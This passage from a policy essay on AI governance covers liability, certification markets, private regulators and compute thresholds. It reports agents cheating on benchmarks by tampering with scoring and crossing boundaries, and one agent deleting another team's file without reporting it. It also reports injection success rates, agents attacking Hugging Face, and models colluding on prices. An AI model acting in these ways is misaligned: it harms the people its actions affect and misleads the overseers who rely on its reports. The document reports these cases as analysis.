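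*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Victims wouldn't have to work out which of many companies was at fault, but businesses that deploy the models would have less reason to be careful.

Friedman would instead make AI companies share whatever a bankrupt rival couldn't pay, with riskier companies paying more. In the example, if a firm with assets of 2,000 causes a loss of 9,000, the other nine pay the remaining 7,000, or about 778 each if they are equally risky. Friedman hopes this would lead them to watch each other and agree on safety measures. But in the original example each of the nine already lost 1 when another firm dropped its checks, so they had a reason to stop it but no way to do so. Friedman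 suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for such agreements, which would remove one obstacle.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. The requirement would prohibit each developer from setting up its own insurer, which would have little reason to be strict. A mutual could inspect its members and raise the premiums of careless ones. The mutual for nuclear plants has the advantage that regulators know where all of the roughly 95 American reactors are and can shut any of them down. An AI mutual could cover the largest developers, but not everyone who has downloaded a model.

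## Can standards and certification make safer AI win customers?

Insurers can push the firms they cover to be careful, but many firms will run AI without insurance. If customers preferred safer AI and could recognise it, every seller would have a commercial reason to provide it. Standards and certificates could help customers recognise it. A standard is a shared specification, such as a message format or a list of required tests. A certificate is a statement from someone other than the seller that a product meets a standard.

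### Why some standards spread and others stall

A standard spreads by itself when each new user makes it more useful to the rest. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. By the following April, OpenAI and Google had both said they would support it, even though it came from a competitor. An agent that supports MCP can use any tool built for it, and a toolmaker that supports it can reach all those agents, so agent developers and toolmakers both gain by adopting it.

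Many safety standards burden the firm that adopts them while benefiting others. Each of the ten firms gives up 3 by keeping its safety checks and saves the other nine a total of 9. Writing the checks into a standard doesn't change either number. A firm will follow the standard only if something else makes it worthwhile, such as a law, a large customer that insists on it, or an insurer that charges more to firms that don't follow it.

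### Fourteen years of securing internet routes

The internet consists of about 75,000 separate networks, which announce to each other which addresses they can reach and mostly accept these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. PCCW, a large international carrier, passed the announcement on to neighbouring networks, and soon two-thirds or more of the internet was directing requests for YouTube to Pakistan. In *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?*, Goldberg calls the incentives "lopsided" because PCCW could have stopped this by filtering its customer's announcements, but YouTube and its users suffered most of the harm.

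A better defence, standardised in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce them. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. Signing does little until other networks make these checks, and they have nothing to check until address holders sign. Suppose hijacks would cost a company an average of £10,000 a year if the false routes reached every network, and signing costs £3,000 a year. Signing pays for itself only once other networks' checks prevent at least 30% of the damage.

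About 4% of routes had signed records when Goldberg wrote in 2014. Among routes using IPv4, the older and more common type of address, the share passed half only in May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). In February 2026, 60.3% had valid records, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. A different count, in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), reached 67.4% in June.

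Pressure from large organisations helped. Many of the biggest carriers now reject false routes, which rarely reach more than a third of the internet, so a company benefits from signing. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) reports that some cloud providers require their customers to sign. A White House (2024) roadmap pushed US government agencies to adopt signing too.

The fastest change came from a central body, China's national registry. It began publishing records for the country's main internet providers in April 2026, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81% within months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Coverage in South Korea, which has some of the world's best networks, was still near zero.

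Incentives explain only part of the delay. Gouda and colleagues found that 47% of the unsigned IPv4 routes would take very little technical work to sign, and they put much of the blame on a lack of clear guidance. But incentives do explain well why protection for the rest of a route has spread so slowly. An attacker can still name the correct owner and invent a short path to it. One standard has every network along the path add its signature, but the protection fails as soon as the route crosses a network that hasn't adopted it. APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022) concludes that the benefit arrives only when the last operator adopts the standard. A newer alternative became widely available only in 2025, and about 0.5% of networks had published records for it by early 2026 (APNIC, *RPKI's 2025 year in review*, 2026).

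### When buyers can't see safety

Safety that protects the buyer should be easier to sell, but only if buyers can tell which products are safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can lose its best products when only the sellers know which ones they are. His example was used cars.

Suppose AI agents come in four levels of testing, with the same number of sellers at each level. Better-tested agents make fewer costly mistakes in the buyer's own business, but buyers can't tell the four levels apart.

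| Testing | Cost to provide | Value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | £75 | £100 |
| Good | £62 | £80 |
| Basic | £52 | £60 |
| None | £30 | £40 |

Every agent is worth more to buyers than it costs to supply, so all of them ought to sell. But buyers who can't tell the agents apart will pay no more than the average value, which is £70. A thoroughly tested agent costs £75 to supply, so its sellers leave the market. That lowers the average to £60, and the sellers of agents with good testing leave because they need £62. The average is then £50, which is too low for the sellers of agents with basic testing, so they leave too. Only untested agents remain, at £40. One sale at each level would have created a total of £61 of value above cost, but a sale of an untested agent alone creates £10.

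An accurate certificate can bring sellers who test their agents back into the market. If it costs £5, a thoroughly tested agent sells for £100 and leaves its seller a profit of £20. Sellers with good testing make £13, and those with basic testing make £3. Sellers who do no testing won't buy a certificate, but buyers can guess from its absence that their agents are untested. The market creates £46 of value in total.

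This works because testing makes an agent worth more to its buyer. If the extra testing protected only strangers, each of the four agents would be worth £40 to a buyer, and even a perfect certificate wouldn't raise their price. Some customers would pay more out of conscience, as some do for fair-trade coffee. More would do so if they were liable for harm their agents did to other people.

### How often do agents cheat?

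Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, published safety data on AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. Until then, most public data of this kind had come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

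Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, running each version of a scenario five times. The results below are from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
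| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A customer trying out this agent would have been pleased to see the free space.

The ranking at the top is uncertain, since Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 50% is much too large to be chance. A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Gemini 4 models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. At least one of 15 such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an Nvidia model. A single safety mark would hide these differences between hazards from a buyer whose agents constantly read emails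 from strangers.

Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. The tracker is too new to tell whether customers will switch to safer models. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer elsewhere, so Gray Swan keeps the test questions private. The deleted file illustrates another problem with relying on customers, because a company cares when its agent harms another of its own teams but may care much less when the file belongs to someone outside the company.

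### Who pays the certifier?

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A certifier that needs its customers' goodwill may be tempted to grade them leniently. In the example above, suppose the certifier starts giving its top mark to agents whose testing is merely good. Buyers who still trust the mark pay £100 for these agents, so the sellers keep £33 instead of £13 and would pay more for the certificate. When buyers realise the standard has dropped, the price falls to £90. If the certifier then passes every agent, the price falls to £70, and the thorough sellers leave again.

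Credit rating agencies did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could try another. The official US inquiry found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Fees were one cause. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. The law also required many investors to hold highly rated securities, which kept up demand for ratings even when they were poor measures of risk. A law that required AI companies to get a certificate, and let them choose who issued it, could likewise keep up demand for certificates that are poor measures of safety.

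Mercure and Abrams (2026), in *The Profitable Market for Climate Risk-Washing*, see this problem among firms that assess climate risk for investment managers, though they don't accuse the assessors of dishonesty. With no accepted method, assessors have to use a lot of judgement, and managers can buy from the assessor whose judgement suits them. AI testing has no settled method either.

Changing who chooses and pays the inspector can make inspections much more reliable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely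 that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

AI evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations.

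*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will give meaningful oversight. Requiring more disclosures could fix the gaps in the employment check, but evaluators would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless a law guaranteed access. Without such a law, evaluators depend least on the developer when they test models that are already on sale and in use by customers.

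### Standards for agents in late 2026

Most of the standards that apply to AI agents either help agents work together or describe how one company should manage its own system.

| Standard | What it covers | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent finds and uses tools and data | Interaction between agents and tools |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents describe their skills and hand over tasks | Interaction between agents |
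| Agent identifiers | Who owns an agent and what it may do | Interaction between agents |
| Activity logs | What an agent did and when | One system, unless firms can match their logs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | One organisation |
| European standards for the AI Act | Testing, data, logging, human oversight and similar duties | One system |

The two protocols have spread because they make agents compatible, and they also provide the connections that a patchwork AGI would need. But some of their protective features are optional. In the 2025 versions, an agent using A2A published a "card" listing its skills but didn't have to sign it, and MCP let each developer decide whether to check who was connecting. An agent can therefore follow both protocols while giving false information about who owns it.

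An identifier linking an AI agent to its legal owner would work like a car's number plate, letting a court, but not strangers, look up the owner. It would mainly protect those the agent might cheat, so honest owners have little reason to pay for one until their trading partners demand it. A permanent identifier also lets companies track everything an owner's agents do, which could deter even honest owners. Temporary identifiers that only a court could link to the owner would reduce this problem.

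Logs are mostly useful to the company that keeps them. In the case of the letting agents' AI systems that gradually came to demand six months' rent in advance, each log would show one system copying terms that were already common nearby. An investigator would need logs from many firms, with matching times and transaction numbers, to find out how the practice spread. Reid and colleagues also list testing groups of agents as a gap in current methods. Accurate certificates for every agent would still leave the market as a whole untested, and a group can develop a bias that tests of single agents miss, as in the naming game.

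In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for views on adapting existing methods of identifying and authorising software. This work directly concerns interaction, but NIST's guidance is voluntary.

European standards have more force. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, which gives companies a reason to adopt it. But the two bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the requirements they are working from concern one system at a time. The Act's closest rule on interaction is that a high-risk system should withstand errors that arise when it deals with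 people or other systems, which does little to protect those people and systems from harm it might cause them.

### Licensing private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They thought that governments would struggle to write detailed technical rules quickly enough. In their scheme:

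1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve it.
3. Every AI company has to choose one of them and pay for its services.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome, perhaps by building AI that monitors their clients' AI. England and Wales have a partial precedent in the Legal Services Act of 2007, under which a public board oversees separate regulators for solicitors, barristers and other lawyers.

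Clark and Hadfield recognised the danger that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could with rating agencies. The threat of losing its licence may be enough to keep a regulator strict. Suppose a strict regulator earns £10 million a year and a lenient one earns £15 million because it attracts more clients. If £1 next year is worth 90p today, staying strict is worth £100 million in total. Leniency is worth less if the government has at least a 5.6% chance each year of discovering it and withdrawing the licence.

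A government should easily notice lax regulation of car safety, because it would soon affect the accident statistics. But suppose leniency gives each of the regulator's 15 clients a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year. The chance that any of them has one that year is only 1.5%, so a government that waited for bad outcomes wouldn't deter the regulator. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods instead, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

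Private regulators would also have trouble with harm that many companies cause together. If two regulators each supervise five of the ten firms, neither can see the whole market. The government could set a target for the whole market, such as a limit on prices or on the number of payment failures, but each regulator would want the other to impose the necessary restrictions, because restrictions annoy clients.

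Most attempts to enact the idea have made participation voluntary. California's SB 813, which was introduced in 2025 and stalled in committee that year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar scheme. Protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to join, but it also makes a lenient certifier more harmful. The threat of damages can persuade one of the ten firms to keep its checks. If an easily obtained certificate blocked claims for damages, the firm could drop its checks and gain 3, and the public would be worse off than with no certificates.

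A government could assign regulators to companies, as the experiment in Gujarat did with auditors, and give more work to the regulators that achieved better results. Companies couldn't then choose a lenient regulator, but they also couldn't leave an incompetent one. They would probably resist the change. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency gave each new security its initial credit rating, but the final law ordered a study first, and issuers still choose and pay their own rating agencies.

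## Can limits on computing power restrain the whole system?

A regulator can see a data centre, even if it may not be able to tell whether a company has skipped its safety tests. Training a leading AI model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which together draw as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. Outsiders can also estimate the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, and that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

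Limits on computing power could bind firms that would never join a safety pact or buy a certificate. How far they could restrain a distributed takeoff depends on whether they apply to a single training run, a single country or the total amount of computing power.

### How governments phased out CFCs

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once put in fridges, aerosols and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Nobody had wanted the damage. No government could have inspected every fridge, but only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply.

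The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited how much each country could produce and import of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. Governments first agreed to halve the amount of CFCs, then to end their production almost completely, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members to switch. Every UN member state eventually joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and a UN-backed scientific panel predicted in 2023 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

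Like CFCs, AI chips have few makers and many users, but the comparison fails in other ways. A kilogram of a particular CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it, whereas the same computing power could help design a medicine or a weapon. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and it came to support the treaty. AI companies have no replacement for computing power, and a country that gave it up might fear losing a military advantage.

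Cheating on a compute limit would also be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban, because inspectors can't find a secret training run by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one banned CFC rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the government cracked down.

### Thresholds, exports, reports and taxes

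A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. It doesn't usually prohibit anything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using one as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine more closely.

| Where | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ | In force |
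| California | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| US federal government | Left to the director of the National Security Agency | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act presumes that models above its threshold pose a systemic risk, and requires their developers to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. The three states require developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, with stricter rules for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The dates for New York and Illinois come from DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the federal position comes from Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). None of these laws limits how much computing power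 a company may use. Even so, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Export controls restrict who can buy the chips. The United States has required licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Despite the controls, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the frontier. The controls may do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, because that depends directly on how many chips they have. But Kimi is open-weight, so companies elsewhere can run it on their own chips.

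Cloud providers could also report who rents large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The department hadn't adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI.

Taxes and caps on total use of computing power would come closest to the Montreal Protocol. A tax could also offset the advantage AI has over workers because employers don't pay payroll tax on it. A cap could limit how many chips companies make or how many operations the chips perform. Most international proposals instead cap individual training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numbers. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two would also prohibit clusters faster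 than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ operations a second would take 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

### A threshold that capable models can pass under

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), so most of the year's Claude models fall outside the three states' definition of a frontier model.

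Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more computing power. The loophole is clearer for a company that makes only efficient models, because it could match last year's leaders without being subject to the states' requirements.

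This loophole is likely to grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many AI tests on a single scale to compare models released years apart. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the operations. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

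| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | $640,000 |

After about 15 months, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold. Small developers may not catch up quite this fast. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 10% more efficient.

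A legislature that wanted to keep covering models of a given ability would have to lower its threshold by a factor of six every year. But even a fixed threshold covers more and more models as developers buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to examine a large number of models or raise their thresholds. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable if the danger comes only from the most advanced models. But if a particular ability is dangerous, such as helping someone make a virus, the threshold has to fall to keep covering the models that have it, so a single threshold can't deal with both kinds of danger.

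In its 2025 AI law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. At present, they largely can't. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

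OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so this limit avoids the problem in the table. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Much of an agent's skill may come from that stage.

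### One training run and a million agents

Even a perfect measure of one model would leave out most of what matters in a distributed takeoff, because the outcome depends on how many agents run on the model, what they do and how they affect each other. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the states' threshold no matter how many copies are running.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 200 billion operations. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second all year performs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The states' threshold for a training run is 10²⁶ operations, enough to run about 300,000 such agents for a year, ignoring the operations needed to read documents. None of the thresholds in the table of laws includes the operations used to run agents.

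Running a model for longer can also make up for training it less. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations if the model had to answer in one attempt. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might show the same ability by making many attempts or reasoning for longer. Developers can also add tools and memory after training, as they do for the specialist agents in a patchwork AGI.

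Limits on total use would cover all this activity, but they wouldn't change how agents interact. Two language models can keep prices high with very little computing power, and the Flash Crash happened on 2010 computers. A cap might also make some problems worse. Suppose the ten firms' safety checks use a tenth of their computing power. A firm that wants to serve more customers can normally rent more chips. If a cap prevents that, the firm can still free up capacity by dropping the checks, so the gain from dropping them might rise from 3 to 5. The regulator could exempt safety checks from the cap, but firms would then have a reason to label other work as safety checks.

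Better algorithms weaken taxes and total caps too. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and an agent completes one task in that time. If it can complete six a year later, a tax would have to raise the hourly price to $12 to keep the price of a task at $2. If efficiency improves sixfold again the next year, the hourly price would have to reach $72. Efficiency may improve at a different rate for running models than for training them, but any steady improvement has this effect. A cap would still slow growth, because without one companies could add chips as well as improve their software. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so even a loose cap might soon start to bind.

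### Rules on running models

Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models in use, by monitoring what they do, verifying what a provider is running or enforcing limits. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them, but it may not be good enough for law enforcement. It works best when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that was running the model itself.

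Cloud providers could do much of this work. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The proposal concerned large training jobs, which a few identifiable customers run for weeks. Checks on the use of trained models would have to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. But these checks would be more useful in a distributed takeoff, because a provider could notice that one customer had gone from running 100 agents to running 100,000 in a day.

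Computing providers could also offer a single point from which to stop many agents at once, which an economy of agents otherwise lacks. An order to the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could halt a large share of all agents, including ones built by different developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) set out recommendations that would let the state order a developer to shut down its models in an emergency, but they aren't yet law. An order that stopped a whole data centre would also stop agents that hospitals and power companies use, so officials would need to know beforehand which agents people could safely do without.

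Rules based on computing power can also apply to a company without covering the harm it does. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it didn't cover the attack.

### Limits on AI research

Final training runs account for a small part of AI developers' chip use. The $139 million run in the table would have cost 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that, by You's figure, Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest of that spending includes serving customers and running experiments. A limit on experiments might affect the speed of a takeoff much more than a limit on any one model.

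METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

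Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies research labour by ten while C stays fixed, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast. If C also rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. A limit on C would therefore slow an acceleration considerably without stopping it. The exponents are rough, and researchers short of chips might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

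California may try something like this. In December 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. The adjustments would matter because if a laboratory's total computing power grows fourfold in a year and the permitted share stays the same, its research computing can also grow fourfold. In Tadepalli's model, that alone would make progress 1.9 times as fast.

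Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research. An agent that fixes a bug for a customer may produce data that helps train the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check its figures. A shared definition of research would let regulators compare laboratories.

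A laboratory that couldn't use some of its chips for research might use them for something else. The think tank IFP proposes that, once automated research passes a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing power into safety research or into running models and developing new uses for them. Moving it into running models could slow the arrival of more capable AI while putting more of today's agents into the economy. That is a good trade if the main danger is a sudden jump in ability, but a poor one if the danger is that firms hand over decisions faster than people can adapt.

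### Power, privacy and evasion

Limiting the total supply of computing power could concentrate power. If nobody could add chips, the existing ones would become more valuable, and the five companies that own most of them would gain. Somebody would also have to decide who could use them. A world body that could refuse anyone computing power would be close to the controlling agent that a distributed takeoff lacks.

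Some designs reduce this danger. Thresholds and the California bill place their burdens on the largest developers, which could help smaller ones catch up. Several countries could also each enforce a published limit on their own companies, as they did with CFCs, without a central body handing out permits. But each country would want evidence that the others were complying, and collecting that evidence is more intrusive for computing power than sampling the air is for CFCs.

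Monitoring how people use models is even more intrusive, because their requests can include medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets. Providers could instead meter each customer's computing power, as utilities meter electricity, without recording what the customer does with it. This would protect privacy fairly well and might be enough to enforce a tax or a cap. But a regulator couldn't tell from these records whether 10,000 agents were answering complaints or breaking into bank accounts. A customer could also stay below a reporting limit by dividing its agents among several providers, unless the providers compared their records.

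Developers can evade limits on training in a similar way, by spreading a run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends requiring owners to register any cluster above a certain speed or amount of memory, tracking chips, auditing companies' accounts and protecting whistleblowers. Suppose owners must register clusters of more than 1,000 chips. A developer who wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days without registering would need 29,000 chips, spread over at least 29 sites. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of discovering each site, they would have at least a 77% chance of discovering one or more.

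These measures could work well against the largest training runs today. But at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, an equally capable model would take only about 800 chips two years later, which would fit in one unregistered cluster with a 5% chance of discovery. The registration limit would therefore have to keep falling. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would already license or monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so inspectors would visit universities and small businesses as well as AI laboratories.
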